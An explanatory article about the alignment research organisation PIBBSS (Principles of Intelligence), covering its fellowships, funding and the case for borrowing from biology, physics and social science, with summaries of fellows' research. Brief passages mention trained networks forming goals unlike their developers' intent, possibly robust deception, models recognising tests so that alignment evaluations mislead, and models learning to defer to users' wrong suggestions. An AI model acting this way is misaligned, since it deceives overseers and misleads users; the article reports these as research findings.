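# PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligence): alignment research drawing on biological, social and complex systems

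## How PIBBSS began, what it runs and who pays for it

Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt) is a non-profit that brings researchers from biology, neuroscience, physics, philosophy, law and the social sciences into work on AI safety. Nora Ammann co-founded it in 2021 as Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS), and it did most of its work under that name. Its main programme, the PIBBSS Fellowship, offers about three months of paid research, usually with a mentor who works on AI safety. The first cohort started in summer 2022, and by mid-2026 PIBBSS counted more than 73 alumni.

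Most of the fellows work on some part of alignment, the problem of making AI systems, including those more capable than people, pursue what their developers and users intend. PIBBSS has supported work on prosaic alignment, agent foundations and interpretability, along with some work on law and governance. Prosaic alignment aims to make AI built with current machine-learning methods safe. Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals and rational decisions are, whatever technology the agent runs on. Interpretability is the study of what a trained network represents and computes internally.

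### Founding, leadership and name

When PIBBSS started, alignment researchers were already borrowing from evolutionary biology, sociology and neuroscience. But borrowing carefully takes detailed knowledge of two fields, and hardly anyone had time to learn a second. Steven Byrnes, who more or less taught himself neuroscience for his alignment research, was the exception. Meanwhile, a systems ecologist or a linguist had probably never come across alignment, had no incentive to work on it, and would have found it hard to learn from outside computer science.

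Ammann and her co-organiser, known as TJ, proposed an institution to fix this. Alignment researchers would suggest projects that needed outside expertise, PIBBSS would find and pay an expert, and the expert and researcher would work together for twelve weeks. One early proposal was to study whether ecologists' models of energy flow and specialisation could help predict if future AI will consist of general agents or many narrow services. The organisers deliberately left the choice of projects to the alignment researchers. They had no good way to tell a deep analogy from a shallow one in advance, so they used a researcher's willingness to spend a summer mentoring a project as a rough measure of its worth. The drawback was that a biologist who noticed something the alignment researchers had missed could not formally propose it, though PIBBSS later loosened this rule.

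Ammann led the organisation until June 2024, when she left for Safeguarded AI, a research programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. She stayed on the board. Lucas Teixeira and Dušan Nešić, who had run the 2023 fellowship with her, took over, and PIBBSS announced the new team and board on 1 July 2024, according to the *PIBBSS* index on the discussion forum LessWrong.

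The organisation seems to have changed its name during 2025. Funders' records from that year still list the grantee under its long name, but one already gives "Principles of Intelligence" as the charity receiving the money. By the start of 2026 the organisation was recruiting as "PrincInt, formerly PIBBSS", though the fellowship kept the old name. The organisation may have dropped the reference to biology and society because it now also recruits mathematicians to study neural networks directly, but it may just as plausibly have wanted a name people can pronounce.

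### How a fellowship works

The 2023 fellowship set the pattern for later ones, and Ammann and Nešić describe it in *Retrospective* (2024). Fellows, typically late-stage doctoral students or postdocs, first joined a reading group on AI risk that TJ had designed, then attended an opening retreat in mid-June. They worked remotely for the first half of the summer. For the last six weeks, PIBBSS housed them together in Prague and gave them desks at Fixed Point, a shared office there. Each fellow wrote project reports at the start, middle and end. Each report had to state the research goal, the plan and how the result might reduce risk from AI, and list the ways the project could fail (a "pre-mortem"). After a second retreat, the fellows presented their work at a public symposium, which drew about 170 visitors.

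The residency, the reports and the symposium were all new that year. The organisers credited the reports in particular with raising the amount and quality of written output. They also noted that the average fellow had about three years more research experience than in 2022, so selection may explain the better output as much as the reports do. Running all this took the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff.

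Most of the 11 mentors took one fellow and some took two. A handful of fellows had no mentor. PIBBSS allowed this only where the organisers liked the proposed research and had good evidence that the person could work alone, and they judged afterwards that it had gone well. Experienced alignment researchers with time to supervise are scarce, so a programme that always needs one per fellow cannot grow much.

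In 2024 the fellowship moved to London, where fellows spent the whole three months at LISA, an office that houses several AI safety groups. PIBBSS hired a dedicated programme director, Clem von Stengel, and dropped the closing retreat to save money, which it later regretted. That year's list of projects has 12 names, including one part-time fellow and a journalist preparing to write about AI safety.

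| Cohort | Place | Fellows | Mentors | Monthly stipend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Remote or shared office; retreats in Oxford and Prague | 20 | 14 | $3,000 |
| 2023 | Remote, then six weeks in Prague | 18 | 11 | – |
| 2024 | London | 12 | 9 or more | – |
| 2025 | – | about 23 (estimate) | – | – |
| Summer 2026 | London | – | – | $4,000 plus housing support |
| Winter 2026–27 | Cape Town | about 20 (planned) | – | $3,000 plus housing, workday meals and a return flight |

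PIBBSS's call for its second cohort, *What can we learn from biological and social systems about designing beneficial AI systems?*, gives the size of the first as 20. The figure for 2025 is an inference. The first three cohorts total 50 people, and PIBBSS reported "over 73" alumni while the summer 2026 cohort was still under way. If that count excludes the 2026 cohort, 2025 had a little over twenty fellows. The 2025 fellowship also had a separate track on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can cooperate with people and with each other.

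PIBBSS has changed its selection process since the first year. Applicants for the Cape Town cohort sent a CV and a statement of 600 to 800 words by 20 July 2026. During the interview rounds that followed, they developed a project and PIBBSS looked for a mentor to match. They did not need to have a project in mind when they applied or pick one from a mentor's list.

### Affiliates and the programmes of 2026

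Three months is short for someone who is also learning a new field. In October 2023 PIBBSS advertised a second programme for longer work, and the first research affiliates started in January 2024. Affiliates received $5,000 a month for full-time work, for six months at first, and a review could extend the post to a year or more. PIBBSS asked them to write a progress report and attend a retreat every quarter. It offered calls with a staff member about every two weeks, help with office space, and money for conferences and computing. It expected to hire two to six people in the first six months, and called the programme an experiment that it might scale up or down.

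Fellows may arrive knowing little about AI risk, but PIBBSS wanted affiliates who already understood it well, had shown good research judgment and could direct their own work. Ammann and Nešić tied the affiliate programme to a shift in strategy from the second half of 2023, towards "more concrete and more inside-view driven research directions". By "inside view" they meant that PIBBSS would back particular lines of work because its own staff found the reasoning behind them convincing. The original fellowship had spread its support across different lines of work and let mentors choose.

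The programmes added in 2026 lean towards mathematics. Iliad, an organisation that recruits mathematicians, theoretical physicists and theoretical computer scientists into technical alignment, had piloted a joint research residency with PIBBSS. It then split that pilot into two programmes (*Announcing: Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship*, 2026). The Intensive is a month of taught coursework in London, scheduled for April, June and August. The Iliad Fellowship, run with PrincInt, is three months of mentored research, and its first cohort was due in London from June to August 2026. Participants who do well on the Intensive can earn a place on the fellowship. Neither programme requires a doctorate, although the fellowship is aimed at the sort of person who has one or is working towards one.

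PrincInt also advertised two-year postdoctoral posts, far longer than anything the fellowship offers, at the Fields Institute, a centre for mathematical research in Toronto. The salary is 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars. The postdocs would study the mathematics behind interpretability, including data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from. They would also apply renormalisation, a method from physics for describing a system at coarser and coarser scales, to neural networks. They can have mentors from the Vector Institute and the Schwartz Reisman Institute, both also in Toronto.

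The Cape Town cohort is the first to run over the northern winter and the first in the southern hemisphere. PIBBSS scheduled it for November 2026 to February 2027, again with retreats at both ends, and the listings site Opportunity Desk (2026) puts the final symposium in spring 2027. AI Safety South Africa had already run a cooperative AI fellowship in the city using PIBBSS's methods, with PrincInt and the University of Cape Town as partners. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* says the foundation provided funding and research oversight.

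### Funding

The first money came from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-making fund within effective altruism, the movement that tries to direct donations and careers to where they do the most good. *December 2021: Long-Term Future Fund Grants* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues) lists $305,000 for the first fellowship, about a seventh of what the fund distributed in that round. Evan Hubinger evaluated the application, relying mainly on the strength of the mentors who wanted to take part. He worried that people from other disciplines, with little background in AI safety, might not stay in the field after the summer. The fund made the grant anyway, partly to find out whether they would. If all 20 fellows drew the full stipend for three months, stipends took $180,000 of the grant and left $125,000 for travel, retreats and staff.

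Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder, then gave $239,000 for the summer fellowship, in March 2023 according to Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)*. That notice covers a later award for the fellowship, made in April 2025, of three grants totaling $1,686,290, about seven times the first amount.

The third institutional funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), organises the evaluation of grant applications for a few wealthy donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. In its procedure, called the S-Process, a panel of evaluators known as recommenders estimate how much good each additional dollar to an applicant would do, a value that normally falls as the grant grows. They then discuss and revise their estimates. The donor separately states how much weight to give each recommender. Software combines the two sets of judgments into proposed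 grants, which the donor can adjust. An applicant can therefore receive a grant with the support of only a few enthusiastic recommenders, if the donor gives them enough weight.

Three of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's twelve recommenders accounted for almost all of PIBBSS's 2025 award. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* breaks down each award by panel, with six recommenders on a main track and three each on tracks for "fairness" and "freedom". PIBBSS received $1,014,000, of which the freedom recommenders accounted for $1,002,000, the main track for $12,000 and the fairness track for nothing. SFF also calculates what an imaginary recommender with everyone's average opinion would give, and for PIBBSS that was zero too. SFF cautions that recommenders often looked beyond their own track that year, so the track labels mean little.

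Most of that sum was also conditional: SFF had already advanced $20,000, but the other $994,000 was a matching pledge. Under the terms in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, the donor pays such a pledge only as the charity raises money elsewhere, at a rate the charity proposes in its application. At one to one, PIBBSS would have to raise $994,000 from other donors to collect all of it. Money from Tallinn or from bodies he funds would not count. Applicants who accept these terms get extra weight in the calculation, so they have a reason to choose a larger but less certain grant. The published lists record the pledges but not how much of them PIBBSS collected.

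| Date | Funder | Paid or awarded outright | Matching pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Long-Term Future Fund | $305,000 | – |
| March 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $239,000 | – |
| Second half of 2023 | SFF | $186,000 | – |
| April 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $1,686,290 | – |
| 2025 | SFF | $20,000 | $994,000 |
| 2026 | SFF | $82,000 | $482,000 |

The outright grants total about $2.5 million, roughly three-quarters of it from Open Philanthropy. SFF's support shrank in 2026 even though its funding round grew from about $34 million to about $64 million, so PIBBSS's share of the round, including pledges, fell from 3 per cent to under 1 per cent.

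The table leaves out individual donors, including Ryan Kidd, who gave $25,000 in 2024. PIBBSS thanked SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Foresight Institute and the Cooperative AI Foundation for funding that year's fellowship. SFF's 2024 round has no entry for PIBBSS, so its contribution was presumably the $186,000 it gave in 2023. The amounts from the other three do not appear to be public, nor does the amount the Cooperative AI Foundation contributed to the earlier fellowship in Cape Town.

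At first, PIBBSS had no charity of its own to receive grants, so its first grant went through EA Switzerland and its 2023 SFF grant through Epistea, a Czech association. The grant records show that by 2026 it had become independent and was receiving grants for other projects. SFF's list for that year names Principles of Intelligence as the receiving charity for $20,000 and a matching pledge of $159,000 to Iliad, and for $170,000 from Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz to a new publication, The Alignment Journal.

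## The argument that natural systems can inform alignment

PIBBSS's case for paying ecologists and linguists to work on alignment has five premises. Ammann, TJ and Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who helped announce the first fellowship, set out these premises piecemeal in 2021 and 2022.

1. The AI systems that most worry alignment researchers do not exist yet, so nobody can study them directly.
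2. Evolution, brains, languages and institutions already show goal-directed, adaptive behaviour, and researchers can study those now.
3. Some principles of such behaviour hold across substrates, meaning whatever material the system runs on.
4. Specialists can carry those principles over to AI and say where the likeness fails.
5. No other institution brings these specialists into alignment.

Shimi compared the predicament in the first premise to having to cure a disease that has not appeared yet, with no patients to examine and no way to test a drug. Ammann took up the same problem in an essay that the *PIBBSS* index dates to August 2022. She pictured a space of all possible kinds of intelligent behaviour and asked how researchers might map the parts that nobody has built. They could experiment with current machine learning and hope the lessons apply to future systems ("tinkering"). They could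 work out mathematically how an ideal reasoner would behave ("idealisation"). Or they could study the intelligent behaviour already around them, which she called "intelligence-in-the-wild". PIBBSS set out to take the third approach, which she thought was rarer in alignment research than the other two.

Ammann's second essay, from October 2022, defends the premise about substrates. It draws on Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer, who pointed out that electricity obeys the same equations whether it comes from a nuclear plant or a windmill. Ammann argued that intelligent behaviour is similar, in that knowledge of one system applies to another if the two do the same job and the behaviour depends more on how the parts are organised than on what they are. She claimed only that the principles "mostly" carry over, and she called the whole approach a bet.

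Her main example of the bet in practice was the work of biologist Michael Levin, who treats a growing embryo as a collective of cells that steers towards a body shape and corrects course after a disturbance. Pezzulo and Levin (2026) describe a field called "Diverse Intelligence" that studies organisms, robots, cyborgs and software together. Some scientists evidently find the premise fruitful, but this doesn't show that what holds for an embryo holds for a language model.

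Hossaini points out in *Modelling the Threat from AI* that living things harness energy to maintain and reproduce themselves, whereas current AI systems pursue goals that someone else assigned. This difference raises a fundamental objection to the argument, because if an organism's goals come from having to keep itself alive, biology may have little to teach us about systems without that need. Ammann's two conditions account for this objection by ruling out an analogy wherever the behaviour depends on something only one of the systems has. But they don't specify which behaviours those are, so researchers have to decide case by case.

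### Epistemic translation

Ammann calls this work epistemic translation, which means building a mapping between two systems that is faithful enough for knowledge of one to hold for the other. The translator has to understand the source field, find what is relevant to the target problem, and put it in a form that people working on the target can use. She thought the main obstacle to translating between a technical and a non-technical field is formalisation. For example, a computer scientist may know that philosophers have argued about justice for centuries but have no way to put any of those arguments into an algorithm.

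Saying that training a neural network is "like evolution" is a metaphor. It may prompt a good question, but it doesn't commit the speaker to a specific claim. A translator must say what in the network's training corresponds to an organism, to fitness and to inheritance, and can turn out to be wrong. Reasoning from first principles starts from definitions, such as that of a rational agent, and derives consequences without needing any natural system to exist. Shimi noted, however, that first-principles work in alignment often takes its inspiration from evolution or the brain.

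### Evolution and learned goals

The best-known analogy in the 2021 announcement came from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors. (Hubinger later evaluated PIBBSS's first grant application.) Evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive fitness, but the humans it produced plan and pursue goals of their own, and often use contraception. Hubinger and his co-authors feared that training could likewise produce a "mesa-optimiser", a network that searches for ways to reach a goal, and that this goal could differ from the one its developers trained it on.

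| | Evolution | Training a neural network | Does it map? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Reproductive fitness | Reward, or low error | Yes |
| Product | Humans with their own goals | A network that may have its own goals | Yes, if such goals form |
| Source of changes | Random mutation and recombination | Usually a calculated step towards a better score | Poorly |
| What the process adjusts | Genes, which then grow a brain | The network's connections themselves | Poorly |
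| Who sets the criterion | Nobody | Developers, who can change it midway | No |

Evolution and training differ in ways that affect how much to worry about misalignment. Evolution could shape human motives only through the genome, and most of what a person learns dies with them. Training acts on everything the network has learned, and developers can stop training, test the network and change the reward. Human evolution therefore shows that a search process can produce something with goals other than the search's own criterion, but it can't be used to estimate how often training will do so.

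A better fit is available if the "organisms" are a model's individual answers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, take this approach to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They treat each pair of prompt and answer as a member of a population. Its "fitness", *ω*, is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Any trait of interest, such as flattering the user, gets a score *s*. The average level of the trait, *T*, then changes by

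Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E[*ω* Δ*s*]

This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. The derivation computes the new average by reweighting the old population by *ω*. Because *ω* averages exactly 1, subtracting the old average leaves a covariance as the first term. This term is selection, which raises a trait's average when the answers that have the trait gain probability. The second term is transmission, the change in the trait within a given answer. It is zero for any trait a reader can judge from the text alone, because a flattering answer stays flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

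Soubki and colleagues then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a user's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on being correct. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test, while those trained with suggestions that were right a quarter of the time or less learned to ignore them. The sample question has four options, so a suggestion that is right a quarter of the time is no better than a guess. Presumably the models learned to defer only when it increased their reward.

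This is a small version of the human case, in which a tendency that helped during selection persists where it no longer helps. But deferring to a suggestion is a habit and doesn't show that the model had formed a goal.

The equation's success isn't strong evidence of shared principles either. The selection terms added up to within 0.033 of the measured change, but the equation is an identity that holds for any population whose make-up changes, so a close match mainly confirms that the sampling was good. Calculating *ω* also requires the model as it is after the training step, so Soubki and colleagues say the equation can account for changes but not forecast them. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) gives the same warning about borrowing the equation. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses it to put natural selection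 and many learning algorithms into one framework. That is useful for bookkeeping, but a fit to any one system is less informative when the identity applies to so many.

Whoever translates an evolutionary idea to AI also chooses which population it applies to. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) applies an evolutionary model to "lineages", meaning the deployed copies of a model or the successive versions of an agent. Selection among lineages favours whatever behaviour makes a lineage grow fastest in the long run, which could be quite different from what earns reward in training. "AI evolves" could mean selection among lineages or selection during training, and an ecologist's advice would depend on which.

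### Why are robust organisms common?

TJ suggested one of the sample projects in the 2021 announcement, "Basins of Robustness in Search Spaces", which shows what PIBBSS hoped to get from a specialist. A "basin" is a region of the search space where small changes leave the behaviour intact. Organisms keep working despite mutations and changes in their surroundings, and evolutionary biologists have two explanations. Robust designs may fill much of the space that evolution searches, so that even a random search would probably land on one. Or they may be rare, and selection favours them because fragile organisms die.

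The project would have asked a biologist how the field tells these explanations apart, and whether anyone has good reason to think the basins are large. TJ wanted to apply the answer to robustness in AI and to corrigibility, an AI system's tendency to let people correct it or shut it down.

If large basins explain robustness, ordinary training should find robust networks without much help. Developers would have to worry about which basin training reaches, because a network can be robustly deceptive as easily as robustly corrigible. The choice of architecture and starting point would matter a great deal. If selection explains robustness, a network will be robust only to the kinds of disturbance that affected its score during training. Developers who want a model to stay corrigible under pressure would have to include that pressure in training and reward the model for staying corrigible. They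 should expect little protection against kinds of pressure they had not thought of.

Recent work on reinforcement learning suggests that the starting point and selection both matter, at least for the related question of which behaviours become common during training. The most practical evidence is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Its researchers wanted to predict a model's behaviour after reinforcement learning from its behaviour just before. The earlier behaviour was informative, but some behaviours became much more or less common during training. Borrowing from population genetics, they got better predictions by combining how common a behaviour was at the start with its "selective advantage", or how much better than average the answers containing it scored.

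Applied to the reward itself, the model gives d*R*/d*t* = *κησ*, where *σ* is the spread of rewards among answers to the same prompt and *κη* is a constant for the training recipe. This follows because training favours an answer in proportion to its advantage, (*R* − mean)/*σ*, and the covariance of this advantage with *R* is *σ*²/*σ* = *σ*. Reward therefore climbs while answers differ in quality and levels off as they converge. The researchers fitted the constant on a single run and used the equation to predict gains across 318 runs. The predictions correlated with the results at 0.79. Unlike the Price equation, these predictions could have been wrong, so their success is much better evidence that some population biology carries over to AI.

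Toy models suggest the same. In the model used in *Physics of RL*, reasoning about how to get reward can start out very rare and still dominate after training, provided the training tasks are diverse enough. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* emphasises the starting point, describing "rich-get-richer" dynamics in which early differences between behaviours grow. But selection can only act on traits that are already present. In a simulation by Soubki and colleagues, a trait could not spread if no available answer displayed it, however useful it would have been.

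These studies do not settle TJ's question, because they measure how common a behaviour is among a model's answers, while the basin hypothesis is about how much of the space of possible networks is robust. A direct test might take networks that reached the same score with and without disturbances in training, damage them slightly, and see which still work.

### Objections and replies

The organisers expected some analogies to be shallow and cited Eliezer Yudkowsky's criticism of forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that start from biology. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* considers the argument that AGI will arrive once computers match the brain's computing power. Yudkowsky replies that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects AGI as soon as computers can draw 20 watts. That comparison is useless because brains and computers use energy so differently, and he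 thinks the same is true of computation. This challenges the fourth premise, that specialists can carry knowledge across fields.

PIBBSS replied that the specialist would know enough about the natural system to spot a superficial similarity, the mentor would catch mistakes about AI, and other researchers would scrutinise anything they both missed. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast is a test case. It used several biological "anchors" to estimate the computing power AGI would need, and put AGI's arrival around the 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander concluded that the brain-based estimate had held up well so far, though nobody can check it properly before AGI exists. The large error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra had estimated at about 30 per cent a year but which was nearer 200 per cent. A later version of the model, with updated figures, forecasts AGI in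 2030.

Alexander concludes that the biological comparison did better than Yudkowsky expected, but that the forecast failed on how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computing power needed, which Yudkowsky had said nobody knew how to predict. A neuroscientist checking the brain figures would have missed this problem, but an expert on algorithms might have caught it, so it makes sense for PIBBSS to pair specialists with mentors. The pairing works less well for AI that does not exist yet, because the mentor is guessing too. The mentor may also judge the analogy leniently, having proposed it.

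PIBBSS could not spot deep analogies in advance, so it relied on mentors' enthusiasm. This is a reasonable way to allocate fellowships, but enthusiasm is better evidence of a mentor's interest than of an analogy's depth. The organisers also argued that a few successes would make up for many failures, which assumes that people can recognise a success.

The organisers also admitted that specialists and alignment researchers might misunderstand each other. Shared words make this worse, and the *PIBBSS* index lists a 2023 essay on such "dirty concepts". The term "reinforcement learning", for example, refers both to the leading account of how people and animals learn and to a method for training AI, so it could mislead researchers into treating a person and a trained model as the same sort of learner. Another sample project, credited to Patrick Butlin, questioned this by citing early evidence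 that people don't learn from praise and criticism in the way the theory implies, which a psychologist would be well placed to notice. The organisers' only reply to the general worry about misunderstanding was that the fellowship would help them find out, which is honest but doesn't answer the objection.

The fifth premise has held up least well. It was plausible in 2021, but by 2026 a Cambridge department of applied mathematics and an AI company were both using ideas from evolutionary theory to study how training changes a model's behaviour. PIBBSS is no longer the only route from biology into alignment, though it can still argue that few others recruit widely across the social sciences and philosophy.

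### Present-day AI as a proxy

Lucas Teixeira restated the argument in 2024 in terms of proxies, existing systems that researchers study to learn about future AI they cannot yet observe. Brains and ant colonies are proxies, and Teixeira added present-day deep-learning systems. The term therefore covers both Ammann's tinkering and her study of natural systems. For each proxy, the question is which of its features more capable AI would share.

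The new wording suits 2026 better than the original did. Highly capable AI agents now exist, and researchers can study many worrying behaviours directly. OpenAI, for example, examines how current models reason about their own situation, hoping to understand this behaviour before it matters more in later models. Nobody can yet study the systems that will come after today's models, so the first premise still holds, but more narrowly. For most questions about the next generation of AI, current models are probably a closer proxy than any animal.

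Current models are still difficult to study. OpenAI's researchers note that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment evaluations, so good behaviour in a test may be weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Natural systems may also remain the better guide to questions that AI's history is too short to answer, such as how institutions hold up over decades. Capable models also give PIBBSS a way to test its analogies, which it lacked in 2021. For example, a biologist who thinks a principle of selection applies to AI can now train a small model to check.

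## What fellows and affiliates brought from other fields

PIBBSS's fellows and affiliates have brought mathematics, experimental methods and legal ideas to alignment research. The idea with the most follow-up work is computational mechanics, a theory from physics that Adam Shai and colleagues applied to transformers, the type of network used in current language models.

### Computational mechanics

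Physicists developed computational mechanics to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. Shai's work applies it to hidden Markov processes. Such a process switches at random between several internal states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and emits a symbol at each step. An observer sees only the symbols, so the best the observer can do is keep a belief state, which is a list of the probabilities that the process is in each state, and update it after every symbol.

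Take a process with two states, A and B, that an observer thinks equally likely at first. A emits "0" with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.3; otherwise they emit "1". After each symbol the process stays in the same state with probability 0.9. If the observer sees a "0", Bayes' rule gives the probability that it came from A:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

The process may then switch, so the belief in A for the next step is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1 ≈ 0.68. Another "0" would raise it to 0.85, and a "1" would lower it to 0.38.

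The general rule does both steps at once. Let *η* be the row of beliefs and *T*⁽ˣ⁾ the table of probabilities that the process emits symbol *x* while moving from one given state to another. The new belief is

*η*′ = *ηT*⁽ˣ⁾ / (*ηT*⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. One consequence is that predicting a process can be far more complicated than running it. A process with a handful of states can send an observer's beliefs through infinitely many values.

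Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, asked whether a transformer tracks belief states when trained only to predict the next symbol. They trained a small transformer on "Mess3", a process with three states and three symbols. At each step, Mess3 stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits its new state's most likely symbol with probability 0.85.

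A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each symbol moves every possible belief towards one corner, which shrinks the whole triangle into a part of itself. Repeating this for every sequence of symbols produces a fractal, which the theory predicted before anyone looked inside the network.

To look for it, the researchers recorded the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads (64 for each position in the sequence). They then used linear regression to find the weighted sums of those 64 numbers that came closest to the three correct probabilities. When they plotted the results, they saw the fractal.

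A regression with 64 inputs can find patterns that aren't there, so the researchers ran several controls. Fitting on a fifth of the data and testing on the rest gave a similar error. When they shuffled which belief was paired with which input, every point collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also sharpened gradually during training, so the architecture alone could not have produced it.

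In Mess3, beliefs contain the same information as the odds of the next symbol, so the network might be storing only the odds. A second process, RRXOR, makes it possible to tell the two apart. It emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ, so several distinct beliefs imply the same odds for the next symbol. Distances between the network's internal representations matched distances between beliefs (*R*² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much better than they matched distances between next-symbol odds (0.31). The match appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all layers. They had not tested whether the network used these beliefs to make its predictions.

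PIBBSS did not start this collaboration. In episode 36 of the podcast AXRP (2024), Shai explained that he was a neuroscientist training rats and had come across computational mechanics years earlier but never found a use for it. Paul Riechers was a physicist with a doctorate in computational mechanics. Another researcher, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, pressed both to apply it to neural networks, and both at first doubted that it could work on transformers.

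A Lightspeed Grant paid for the first experiments, according to Shai's earlier forum post of the same title. PIBBSS then supported Shai as an affiliate, and Lucas Teixeira of PIBBSS co-wrote the paper. Shai and Riechers credit PIBBSS with helping them set up Simplex, the research organisation behind most of the later work. PIBBSS probably helped most by letting Shai continue full-time once the idea had begun to look promising.

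The 2024 result raised the question of how a transformer computes its beliefs. Bayesian updating processes symbols in order, with each update building on the last, whereas a transformer's attention mechanism processes all the earlier symbols at once and adds up a contribution from each. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, derived what attention could achieve under that restriction. Attention would start from the long-run average belief and add the correction that each earlier symbol justifies on its own.

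For Mess3, each correction should be multiplied by 1 − 3*x* for every step back, where *x* is the probability of moving to each of the other states. In a network trained with *x* = 0.15, the attention weights fell to roughly the predicted 0.55 of their value with each step. Just after attention, the activations formed a different fractal from the correct one, and the next part of the network turned it into a close match.

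Representing beliefs about a complicated world could take more dimensions than any network has. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on a single stream of symbols that merged the output of five independent processes. Tracking every combination of states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's activations. A network tracking every combination would have needed 135. Networks learned the compact form early in training, even when added noise made it less accurate. If large models do the same, researchers may be able to study them one part at a time.

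All these networks were small and trained on artificial data. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open-source language models with up to 9 billion parameters. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of which they designed. Linear regression recovered the belief states with a peak *R*² between 0.83 and 0.99.

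The researchers also tested whether the models use this information. When they overwrote a model's belief with another, its predictions shifted to fit the new belief, and inserting a random belief had no such effect. This is good evidence that the models use the representation, but changing a belief also changes the next-symbol odds it contains, which may account for some of the shift. The researchers also chose processes that the models could already predict well. Ordinary text is much messier, and nobody has shown that models represent it in the same way.

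An outside replication suggests that the match to Bayes' rule is only approximate. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 networks on Mess3 for ten times as long as the original, and the fit kept improving. But in a single run a hundred times as long, the error eventually rose and then began to level off. A finite transformer cannot calculate the exact beliefs, so this one may have been settling on a nearby approximation.

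Shai and Riechers hope the theory will help with safety by giving interpretability tools a benchmark with known answers, and by predicting how models will behave on unfamiliar inputs. It has already correctly predicted networks' internal geometry and some of their behaviour. Simplex (2025) trained networks on tosses from many coins with different biases, then showed them tosses from a fair coin. As the theory predicted, the networks' forecasts got worse over the first tosses before they improved. But the theory has yet to predict a behaviour that worries alignment researchers, such as deception.

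### Cultural evolution among language-model agents

Aron Vallinder, a 2024 fellow, borrowed the Donor Game, an experiment researchers use to study indirect reciprocity, where people help a stranger because a good reputation will bring them help from others later. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had language models play the game over several generations to see whether cooperative norms would develop and spread.

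Twelve agents start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds in pairs. In each pair, one agent decides how much to give, and the other receives twice that amount. Agents alternate between the two roles and never meet the same partner twice, so they cannot repay a favour directly. The donor sees what share the recipient gave away in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round had given the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. The donor can therefore tell whether a recipient who gave little was refusing to help someone who had also given little.

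The six richest agents survive. Six new ones read the survivors' strategies and write their own, and the process repeats for ten generations. If nobody gives anything, everyone finishes a game with 10 units. If everyone always gives everything, half the agents hold 30 units each after the first round and the total doubles in every later round, so agents finish with an average of 30,720 units.

| Model | Cooperation over ten generations | Effect of allowing punishment | Encounters with punishment |
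|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Took hold in three of five runs | Resources rose | 0.06% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Rose in several runs, then crashed | Resources fell sharply | 14.29% |
| GPT-4o | Declined slightly in all five runs | Little change | 1.65% |

Whether Claude's agents came to cooperate seems to have depended on how generous the first generation was. First-generation agents gave away an average of 50, 53 and 54 per cent in the three runs where cooperation took hold, and 44 and 47 per cent in the two where it didn't. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society whose initial generosity is below some threshold will end in mutual defection, though five runs are too few to establish that such a threshold exists. Reputation also mattered, as cooperation was weaker when donors could see only one round back.

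In the punishment variant, a donor could spend some units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. This option helps people sustain cooperation in laboratory experiments. Claude's societies became richer with it, even though their agents used it in only about 6 of every 10,000 encounters. The threat of punishment may have been enough, or those runs may have started out more generous. Gemini's agents punished one recipient in seven and left everyone poorer.

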